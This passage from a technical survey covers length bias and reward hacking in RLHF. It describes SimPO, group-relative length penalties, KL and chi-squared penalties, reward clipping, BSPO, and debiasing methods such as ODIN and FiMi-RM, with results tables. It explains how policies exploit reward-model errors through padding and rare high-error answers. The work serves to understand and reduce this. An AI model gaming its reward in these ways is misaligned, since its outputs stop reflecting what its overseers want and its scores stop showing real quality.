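Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x).

The loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ), where the margin γ is the amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's.

The division by |y| matters because a log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, one for each token. If every token contributes −1 on average, an answer of 150 tokens has a total of −150 and one of 300 tokens has −300. To rank the longer answer first by its total, training would have to raise its average above −0.5 per token, which means raising the typical probability of a token from 37% to 61%. If the answers are ranked by their averages instead, raising the longer answer's average to −0.9 is enough. Without the division, training increases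 the probability of long answers far more than is needed to fit the preferences.

When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the policy wrote long, repetitive text. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which is close to the value before preference training.

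The next table compares length-controlled win rates for DPO, DPO with Park and colleagues' length term, and SimPO. "Base" means Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model themselves, and "Instruct" means they started from the developer's chat version.

| Method | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
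| DPO with length term | 17.4% | 27.3% | 17.6% | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

The length term helped by 2.3 points in one setting and changed results by less than one point in the others, a much smaller benefit than Park and colleagues reported at matched length. SimPO did best in every setting, with or without correcting win rates for length. Length normalisation explains only part of SimPO's lead, since its win rates for the two Mistral models fell to 16.8% and 30.9% when γ was set to zero.

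SimPO does not penalise length, so the policy can still learn a preference for longer answers from the labels. Llama-3-8B Instruct's answers became about 4% shorter after SimPO. Meng and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on pairs ranked by ArmoRM, and its answers became about 17% longer, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%.

SimPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which limits how far the policy can exploit errors in its reward. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested what happens without that limit. They show that SimPO corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy (the unpredictability of the policy's answers), plus length normalisation and the margin as practical additions. Longer answers can earn a larger bonus, so they divided the bonus by length too.

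They then trained Pythia models on TL;DR with this bonus in place of the KL penalty, scoring new answers as the policy wrote them. At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, models of all three sizes overoptimised, whatever the size of the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower, and its summaries won no more often than the reference model's. They ran each configuration only once, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation here either.

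### Penalties that depend on the prompt

A charge of α per token treats 300 tokens alike whether the prompt asks for an essay or a yes or no. Several penalties from 2025 and 2026 compare an answer with other answers to the same prompt instead. They build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and related algorithms, which sample a group of answers to each prompt and compute an advantage for each one:

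A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

In mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, developers can apply the length penalty only to correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets 1 − α · f, where f rises from 0 to 1 with the answer's length relative to other correct answers to the same prompt. A reward model's scores don't have this boundary between correct and wrong answers.

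NVIDIA describes a version for RLHF in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its report on the model of that name. It raises the rewards of answers that are short relative to their group and lowers those of longer ones, so that the adjustments within each group add up to zero. The shortest answers can get a further bonus if their quality scores are among the best. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

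Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, object that a policy can earn an additive bonus for brevity however bad its answers are. Their method, GR³, multiplies the reward instead:

R′ = R / (1 + α · |y| / mean length of the group).

With α = 0.5, two answers of 150 and 300 tokens have a mean length of 225, so the method multiplies their rewards by 0.75 and 0.60. If both answers have a reward of 0.9, the shorter one leads by 0.135 after rescaling. If both have a reward of 0.1, it leads by only 0.015, so a bad answer gains little from being short.

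The rescaling works only if rewards are never negative. If both answers have a reward of −1, the rescaled rewards are −0.75 and −0.60, so the longer answer scores higher. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so a developer must first map them to positive numbers, and the mapping affects how strong the penalty is.

Li and colleagues compared additive and multiplicative length penalties. At every strength they tried, the additive penalty quickly shortened the answers and lowered the task reward, while the multiplicative penalty kept improving the task reward. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, additive penalties improved the trade-off between score and length.

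In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) identify a problem with any method that changes rewards before computing advantages. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.53, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.46, with a mean of 0.50. Adding a brevity bonus of 0.08 to the last answer's reward moves it from lowest to highest. It also raises the mean to 0.52, so the answer with 0.51 falls below average and training makes it less probable, although its own reward has not changed. When Weng and colleagues applied GR³ to stored groups of answers, 11.7% of the advantages changed sign, compared with 0.3% when they first reduced the same rewards to two values.

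Their own method, quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS), computes advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus only to answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for such answers. Length can therefore never change the sign of an advantage. The bonus is larger the more similar the rewards of the positive-advantage answers are.

Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR³ and NVIDIA's method, using a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and settings that shortened answers by about 30%. They averaged scores over three benchmarks covering instruction following, difficult prompts and creative writing.

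| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | GLM-4.7-Flash tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| No length control | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| NVIDIA's method | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept 98% to 102% of the improvement from training, and the other two methods kept 68% to 76%. QGLAS's developers made this comparison and chose the settings for the other two methods.

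It is also only indirect evidence about length bias. Training without length control lengthened the output by 10% to 11%, and all three methods cut it to about a quarter below its original length, so they did much more than undo the reward model's effect. The token counts include the reasoning that the models write before they answer, so the answers themselves may have shrunk by more or less than the totals did. Both models scored lower on the instruction-following benchmark after training, with or without length control.

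## Limiting the policy and the size of the reward

A length penalty corrects one known bias. A developer who doesn't know which features a reward model overrates can instead limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, or how much reward a single answer can receive. These limits apply equally to length, lists and a confident tone, so they don't require measuring the bias, but they also hold back real improvements.

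### What the KL penalty charges for

The KL penalty penalises the policy for departing from the reference model, whatever the reason. Suppose that quality and length are independent and normally distributed among the reference model's answers to a prompt. The standard deviation is 0.1 in reward for quality and 50 words for length, and the reward model adds 0.002 per word. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gains 0.1 in reward from better answers and another 0.1 from writing 50 more words. Tripling β cuts both gains to a third, so half of the total gain still comes from length. The stronger penalty reduces the length bias and the improvement in quality by the same proportion.

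A change can also add little KL divergence without being useful. If the policy writes extra text as the reference model would, the text itself adds no divergence, because the policy differs only in how often it continues instead of stopping. Suppose the reference model stops after each paragraph with a probability of 50%, so its answers average two paragraphs. A policy that stops with a probability of 25% averages four, and its KL divergence is only 0.52 nats. Suppose another policy always gets one date right that the reference model gets right 1% of the time, and changes nothing else. Its divergence is 4.6 nats, nearly nine times as much as from doubling the length.

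The penalty can also abruptly stop limiting length as β falls. If each paragraph in this example adds 0.2 to the reward, the optimal policy averages 3.3 paragraphs at β = 0.6, 5.7 at 0.4 and 38 at 0.3. Below about 0.29, the reward for another paragraph outweighs the penalty at any length, and the policy writes until it reaches the generation limit. There is no such threshold when lengths follow a bell curve, because very long answers are then much rarer.

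### Tests of the KL penalty

Singhal and colleagues raised the weight of the KL penalty in PPO from 0.04 to 0.12. With larger weights, training did not converge. The table compares this change with two others, explained below: one rescales the rewards and the other omits long answers. It gives mean lengths in tokens and win rates against standard PPO, as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

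| Training | WebGPT length | WebGPT win rate | Stack length | Stack win rate | RLCD length | RLCD win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 100 | 42% | 203 | 42% | 59 | 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 50% | 257 | 50% | 94 | 50% |
| Tripled KL weight | 120 | 45% | 250 | 45% | 97 | 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 | 49% | 249 | 46% | 82 | 41% |
| Long answers omitted | 127 | 48% | failed | failed | failed | failed |

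On WebGPT, the stronger penalty prevented 85% of the increase in length. On Stack it prevented only 7 of the 54 extra tokens, and on RLCD the answers were slightly longer than under standard PPO, although their average reward fell from 5.5 to 5.2. The win rate was significantly below 50% on all three datasets. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, which could partly explain the low win rate on WebGPT but not on RLCD, where the answers did not become shorter.

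Singhal and colleagues conclude that changes to PPO leave the share of the reward gain due to length roughly constant, as in the bell-curve example. Their comparison of answers of equal length supports this only loosely, because the stronger penalty raised the share not due to length on WebGPT and lowered it on RLCD.

For *ODIN*, Chen and colleagues tried KL weights from 0.0025 to 0.02 with PPO, along with several learning rates and other settings. Larger weights prevented excessive growth in length but also kept the policy closer to the original model and lowered the scores GPT-4 gave it. When Chen and colleagues also capped the reward, the KL weight made little difference to the best scores at about the original length.

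They also tested a limit on the size of each training update. PPO stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one exceeds 1 + ε. This restrains how far the policy moves from its own recent version, not from the reference model. A smaller ε improved the best GPT-4 score at a given length by around 2.5 points. When the reward was capped, a smaller ε no longer consistently helped, and ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.4 both did better than 0.2.

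In these experiments, more reuse of answers from a slightly older version of the policy made longer answers more likely, even though that version had had less time to learn to exploit the reward model. Scores near the original length were also lower than when every update used fresh answers.

A policy can reach the same KL divergence through a strong KL penalty or a short training run with no penalty. Gao and colleagues compared the two, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score but made no measurable difference to the gold reward. It only made the gold reward level off earlier, which they compare to early stopping. They left the penalty out of their other reinforcement-learning experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

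They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. It is still compatible with the ensemble experiments in which a small KL penalty prevented the late fall in gold reward, since stopping the policy before the peak would also prevent it. All of these comparisons concern overall reward, not length.

### Rare answers with extreme scores

Holding the KL divergence close to zero does not always protect against errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence while being no better than the reference model. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if

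e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Very large values are then much more common than under a bell curve. In the construction that proves the theorem, the policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and occasionally gives an answer whose reward is inflated by an enormous error.

Suppose the reward model's error on an answer exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers, and a policy that gives these once in 100,000 answers raises the average reward by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require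 a divergence of at least 112 nats.

Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without bound if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can be harmful. For example, if they vary most among mediocre answers, the highest-scoring answers will be mediocre. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality also explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall.

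To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored about 1.9 above the average for ordinary text but was extremely improbable under Llama. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out worse ones.

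Kwa and colleagues also doubt that ordinary training would find the policies in their proof, which are only one of many families with high reward. Length is unlikely to cause such extreme errors because the generation limit caps the number of words. A constant reward per word can cause harm even when the errors have light tails, as the paragraph example shows, but the theorem about independent errors doesn't cover this case if length also affects quality.

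### A chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. For whole answers to one prompt, this is

χ² = E_ref[(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) − 1)²],

where the average runs over the reference model's answers. Squaring the ratio makes it very expensive to turn a rare answer into a common one. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that costs 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and the one that costs 0.0003 nats has one of about 100 million.

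The argument for this penalty starts from the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward over the reference model's answers. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error, and this error has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². It follows that

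gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, a policy that gains 0.4 standard deviations in proxy reward must gain at least 0.125 in true reward. Maximising the proxy reward minus this penalty therefore maximises a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the strength of the penalty in raw reward units as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation, so a proxy that correlates strongly with the true reward needs little regularisation.

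Choosing this strength requires an estimate of r, which in turn requires some measure of the true reward. If the estimate comes from labellers who favour long answers, their preference counts as part of the true reward, and the guarantee does not protect against it. With an unbiased estimate, the penalty covers errors due to length along with all others, but it guarantees only that true quality improves, so answers may still grow longer. If lengths are normally distributed, shifting the mean by one standard deviation gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.7, shifting it by two gives 54, and shifting it by five gives about 70 billion. The penalty therefore discourages extreme shifts in length much more strongly than moderate ones.

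Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in RLHF. Outside language models, they applied the penalty to the occupancy measure, the distribution of the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes there. They estimated the divergence with a separate network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL penalties and often led to higher true reward. They measured success by true reward, so the results do not establish how much the penalty reduces length bias.

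### Clipping, scaling and omission

Limiting the reward reduces how much the policy can gain by changing, without directly restricting how it changes. The simplest method is clipping, which replaces every reward above c with c and every reward below −c with −c. If c = 4, answers that score 4.5 and 6 both receive 4, so the policy gains nothing by padding the first answer to raise its score to 6. Clipping doesn't change rewards between −4 and 4, so the policy can still gain as much from padding within that range.

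In *ODIN*, Chen and colleagues tried reward limits of 2 and 4 with PPO. A suitable limit raised the scores GPT-4 gave to policies whose answers were about as long as the original model's. Clipping also helped ReMax, a simpler algorithm, but a limit of 1 interfered with learning because the policy could no longer benefit from finding better answers. They found no rule for choosing the limit in advance.

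One difficulty with limiting the reward is that each prompt's rewards include an undetermined constant. A limit of 4 gives every answer the same reward if a prompt's answers all score between 4 and 7, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt, but it has no effect on a prompt whose answers score between −1 and 2.

Singhal and colleagues tested reward rescaling, which subtracts a moving average of recent rewards and divides by a moving average of their standard deviation σ. Subtracting a constant does not change which policy is optimal, and dividing by a constant σ has the same effect on the objective as multiplying the KL weight by σ. Singhal and colleagues report that σ stayed fairly constant during training, so rescaling is mostly another way of setting the strength of the KL penalty, although it can also affect how smoothly training runs.

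Rescaling shortened the answers on all three datasets. On WebGPT, it limited the increase in length almost as much as tripling the KL weight did, and its win rate of 49% was not significantly below that of standard PPO. On Stack and RLCD, the win rate fell significantly.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced answers above a certain length with others drawn at random from the same batch, so that the policy would not learn from the long ones. On WebGPT this kept the average length to 127 tokens, again without a significant loss in win rate. On Stack and RLCD the reward did not rise during training. None of the interventions in the table brought length back to the reference model's.

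Constrained PPO, a method from 2023, caps the policy's average reward instead of the reward for each answer. Developers first train a policy without a KL penalty to find the proxy reward at which true quality peaks, then train another that stays close to the reference model while reaching only that reward. However, policies with the same average proxy reward can differ in quality. When Dai and colleagues tried the method, the proxy reward stayed near its target, but the gold reward kept changing and answer lengths varied unpredictably during training.

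### Bounded reward shaping

A smooth alternative to clipping passes the reward through the sigmoid function:

R′ = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is a reference answer to the same prompt. R′ is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers the policy's answer to the reference answer. It always lies between 0 and 1, and the subtraction removes the constant for the prompt, which is the difficulty with simple clipping.

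Suppose the reward model adds 0.002 to an answer's reward for each word. When the two answers have equal rewards, an extra word adds 0.0005 to R′. When the policy's answer leads by 2, an extra word adds 0.0002, and when it leads by 4, less than 0.00004. Lengthening an answer that already scores well therefore adds almost nothing to R′, and with a KL penalty, training puts little pressure on the policy to lengthen it further.

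Bounding the reward with a sigmoid function limits how far the policy can exploit a length bias in RLHF, but it does not correct the bias. As the reward nears its upper bound, improvements in quality lose value at the same rate as extra length. If adding 100 words to an answer raised the reward as much as correcting an error in it before the transformation, it still does afterwards. The sigmoid also preserves the order of the answers to a prompt, so best-of-n selects the same answer as before.

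Bounding the reward removes the danger of heavy tails, since no single answer can earn an enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues note that the bound must apply to each answer. If a bounded function is applied to the policy's average reward instead, a few extreme answers can still bring the result close to its maximum while barely increasing the KL divergence.

Bounding is also unsuitable where the true reward can be very large. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. With a bounded reward, the agent would have no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A Bradley–Terry score does not measure the size of a benefit in this way, so the problem matters less for ordinary chat answers, though too tight a bound can still hide the difference between a good answer and an excellent one.

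### Staying within the reward model's data

Distance from the reference model is only an indirect guide to where the reward model is reliable, because some distant answers resemble the reward model's training data and some nearby ones do not. Dai and colleagues therefore developed behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which restricts the policy to answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

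Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the preference data. Adding this output hardly affects how accurately the model ranks answers. An answer counts as supported if the model gives every token in it a probability above 0.0001 after the preceding text. In three PPO runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons between supported answers, but on only 58% to 62% of those involving unsupported ones. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

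BSPO uses this test in PPO's value function, the network that predicts how much reward a partly written answer will earn. When the policy writes an unsupported token, training sets the predicted value to a fixed low number (−15 in the experiments); otherwise it updates the prediction as usual. The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens, whereas a KL penalty or a penalty on ensemble disagreement can also lower the reward for answers that the reward model scores accurately. Dai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, each update improves the policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens. The proof measures improvement by the reward model's own score, so it does not guarantee better answers if that score is biased within the supported region.

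In the BSPO experiments, Alpaca-7B was trained against proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, with a gold model of 8 billion. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with every proxy, and its gold reward kept rising while that of most other methods eventually fell. It also avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than policies trained with KL penalties of various strengths. When 15% of the training labels were wrong, every method did worse, but BSPO still performed best.

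Dai and colleagues also recorded answer length. Answers approached the generation limit under standard PPO and under an ensemble with a variance penalty. They were shorter under a KL penalty and under an ensemble that used its lowest score, and BSPO's answers fell in between. Dai and colleagues describe the length of BSPO's answers as appropriate, but they did not compare answers of equal quality or measure how much extra words raised the reward.

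BSPO does not directly prevent padding, because every token in a superfluous paragraph can be plausible after the preceding text. Even if an answer has a 99% chance of ending at a given point, judging by the preference data, the remaining 1% can leave many possible next words above the threshold of 0.0001. The method probably blocks repetitive or strange text more effectively than fluent wordiness. Dai and colleagues say that it addresses errors on unfamiliar answers and assumes a reward model that has learned the preferences well.

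A test without a gold model used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original preference labels, and GPT-4o compared the answers. The PPO policy beat the initial model in 51% of comparisons after 79 steps but only 47% after 158, although its reward kept rising. Between the same two points, the win rate went from 53% to 52% when the reward was the lowest score in an ensemble, and from 58% to 62% with BSPO. These win rates are not adjusted for length.

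## Separating length from quality in reward-model training

Penalties and limits on the policy leave the reward model's own bias in place, so another group of methods changes how the reward model is trained. Most add a separate component to learn the preference for length, then remove that component before RLHF. Preference labels don't record why one answer won, so each method needs another way to estimate how much of a preference is due to length.

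### A small expert that absorbs the bias

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together with a technique called product of experts. The main expert has 7 billion parameters and the small one 560 million. Their scores are multiplied,

r̂(x, y) ∝ r_main(x, y) · r_small(x, y),

and both models learn from the usual loss on the combined score, −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)). After training, developers discard the small expert and use only the main one in PPO.

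Suppose the small expert gives the longer of two answers an 80% chance of being preferred, while the main expert gives it 50%. Multiplying these probabilities and rescaling them gives 80%. This prediction is off by 20 percentage points if people preferred the longer answer and by 80 if they preferred the shorter one, so the main expert learns four times as much in the second case. Without the small expert, it would learn equally from both. Park and colleagues' length term for DPO works in a similar way, but the developer chooses the size of the effect instead of having the small expert learn it.

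No term in the loss makes the small expert learn about length, so Shen and colleagues rely on its size and a higher learning rate, which should make it learn simple patterns first. They also add Gaussian noise to its input token embeddings, which blurs the meaning of the text but leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

The method removed part of the bias. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for one based on LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for one based on Alpaca. PPO with an ordinary reward model raised the average length of Alpaca's answers from 513 to 689 (probably characters, since generation stopped at 512 tokens). With the main expert, the average was 586, so the method prevented a little over half of the increase. With the small expert, the average was 684,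 which suggests that this expert had learned to favour length.

Human judges gave the policy trained with the main expert a win rate of 57.5% against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-4 gave it 59.6%. Shen and colleagues used a limited number of samples for the human evaluation, and they acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

The small expert also seems to have learned more than length. In a test with BLOOMZ, it matched 66.6% of held-out labels, compared with 67.5% for the main expert. Always choosing the longer answer would match about 58% on a closely related dataset. The small expert therefore probably learned some useful information about quality, so training did less to teach that information to the main expert.

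### ODIN: two heads on one network

*ODIN* replaces the small expert with a second output layer, or head, and tells it explicitly to learn length. Both heads take the same embedding h of the prompt and answer. The quality head computes r_Q = w_Q · h, the length head computes r_L = w_L · h, and the ranking loss applies to their sum:

−log σ(r_Q(x, y_w) + r_L(x, y_w) − r_Q(x, y_l) − r_L(x, y_l)).

This loss cannot separate the two scores by itself. The sum of the heads equals (w_Q + w_L) · h, which is what a single head would compute, and any division of the weights between the heads gives the same loss. Chen and colleagues therefore add a term based on the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

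|ρ(r_Q, |y|)| − ρ(r_L, |y|).

The term's lowest possible value is −1, when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score increases perfectly linearly with length. Training computes the term separately for the preferred and rejected answers in each batch.

A further term, |w_Q · w_L|, pushes the weights of the two heads towards orthogonality, so that they use different directions of the embedding. Orthogonal weights don't guarantee uncorrelated scores, because the embedding's components may vary together. Both added terms could also reach their minimum if w_Q shrank to zero, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. The full loss is the ranking loss plus the correlation and orthogonality terms, each with a weight of 1. Only r_Q serves as the reward in RLHF.

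The reward model was trained from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. On test data, the quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length. Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.01 between quality score and length, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%, although the preferred answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs.

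Chen and colleagues compared the trained policies at equal answer length, as in their tests of length penalties. With both PPO and ReMax, the best GPT-4 scores were higher for policies trained with ODIN than for those trained with the ordinary reward model wherever answers averaged at least 210 tokens. The original model's answers averaged 220. ODIN did better even though the ordinary reward model was used with reward clipping and length penalties, and with a larger search over training settings. Adding the orthogonality term to the correlation term also improved the policies.

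In one published example, two policies explained the LaTeX command `\multirow{5}{*}`, which makes a table cell span five rows. ODIN's policy said in 96 tokens that the command creates a cell spanning multiple lines. The policy trained with ReMax and the ordinary reward model used 285 tokens and wrongly said that the command centres a row of five items.

### What a correlation of zero can hide

ODIN's quality score still ranked pairs much more accurately when people preferred the longer answer (82.4% correct) than when they preferred the shorter one (45.4%). The ordinary reward model ranked 86.8% and 39.3% correctly. ODIN had almost removed the correlation with length, but it narrowed the accuracy gap only from 47.5 to 37 percentage points.

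Part of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, since longer answers are often better. The gap may also remain because ODIN pools answers to different prompts when it computes the correlation between length and reward. The reward model can then lower the correlation by adding a constant to all the rewards for a given prompt, which the preference data leave undetermined.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 per word. The answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words, those to another have 400 and 500, and people prefer the longer answer each time. If the model also subtracts 0.6 from both answers to the second prompt, the preferred answers to both prompts score 0.4 and the rejected ones 0.2. Reward then no longer rises with length among the preferred answers or among the rejected ones. But within each prompt the longer answer still scores 0.2 higher, and best-of-n and RLHF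 exploit this difference. *ODIN* reports no correlations within prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gap arises this way.

A Pearson correlation also misses nonlinear relations. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words receive average rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, even though a policy can gain a full point on any question by writing 200 words. Rank correlations such as Kendall's τ are also zero here, because reward rises between 100 and 200 words and falls between 200 and 300.

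### Fitting a curve to the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, developed a method called FiMi-RM that first learns the shape of the relation between length and reward. Training has three stages:

1. An ordinary reward model learns from preference pairs and acquires the usual length bias.
2. A small network, with about 6,400 parameters, learns to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. Its prediction f(|y|) can follow a curve. Training maximises |ρ(r, f(|y|))|, the size of the correlation between the prediction and the actual reward.
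3. The reward model trains further on the ranking loss plus |ρ(r, f(|y|))|, which now pushes the correlation towards zero. The two models take turns every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

This loss uses the correlation between the reward and a learned function of length, so it can detect a nonlinear relation. The average reward at each length is the function of length most strongly correlated with the reward. If the small network fits that average perfectly and the correlation still falls to zero, the average reward must be the same at every length. But the averages still mix answers to different prompts, so the problem with prompt constants remains.

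In the fitted curve for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter and in places fell slightly, so a constant penalty per token would not fit it.

Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, a length penalty and ODIN on dialogues from Anthropic's data. The table gives accuracy on all test pairs, then on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and on pairs where it was shorter. The last two columns describe the answers each reward model chose from eight samples. The win rate is measured against the fine-tuned model's own answers, with AlpacaEval's correction for length.

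| Base model | Reward model | All pairs | Preferred longer | Preferred shorter | Win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 179 |
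| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 158 |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63.5% | 168 |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 123 |

FiMi-RM cut the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 to 8 points with Qwen and from 33 to 3 with Gemma, while ODIN left gaps of about 20 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

FiMi-RM's advantage held in policy training. With DPO on pairs relabelled by the reward models, it gave the highest length-controlled win rate for both base models. The resulting policies' answers averaged 174 and 189 tokens, compared with 254 and 267 with the ordinary reward model. With GRPO, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit reward-model errors, the length-controlled win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4% and answers became 22% shorter.

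The curve itself contributed less than these results suggest. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line and kept the rest of the procedure, the best-of-8 win rate with Qwen was 71.7%, compared with 72.6% for the full method. That difference could easily be due to chance on a benchmark of 805 prompts. Polynomial regression, which can also follow a curve, lowered the win rate to 67.1%, below that of the ordinary reward model. These tests therefore don't establish that fitting a curve is better than fitting a line.

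### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

ODIN and FiMi-RM both aim for a reward that doesn't depend on length. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that people have good reasons to want longer answers to some questions. A user who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old may want detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a direct answer. In their view, suppressing length equally for every prompt removes information that the reward model needs.

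Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads, correlation term and orthogonality term, but does not discard the length head. A third head reads only the prompt and outputs a weight g(x), and the reward is

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + g(x) · r_L(x, y).

The main ranking loss applies to this combined reward. The quality and length heads each have a ranking loss of their own as well.

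If the length head adds 0.002 per word, 100 extra words raise the reward by 0.16 on a prompt with a weight of 0.8, but by only 0.02 on one with a weight of 0.1. The weight determines how much length counts but doesn't set a target length. On the first prompt, each further 100 words would add another 0.16 even if they didn't improve the answer, so a policy under strong optimisation could still pad its answers there.

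Bu and colleagues tested ALBM on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B. They compared it with an ordinary reward model, ODIN and a reward model trained on data balanced by length. The table gives the rank correlation between reward and length, accuracy, and the average length of the answers after PPO. It also shows how often each policy won and lost against the ordinary reward model's policy, as judged by GPT-4o.

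| Reward model | Correlation | All pairs | Preferred longer | Preferred shorter | Answer length | Won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 261 | n/a |
| Balanced data | −0.11 | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
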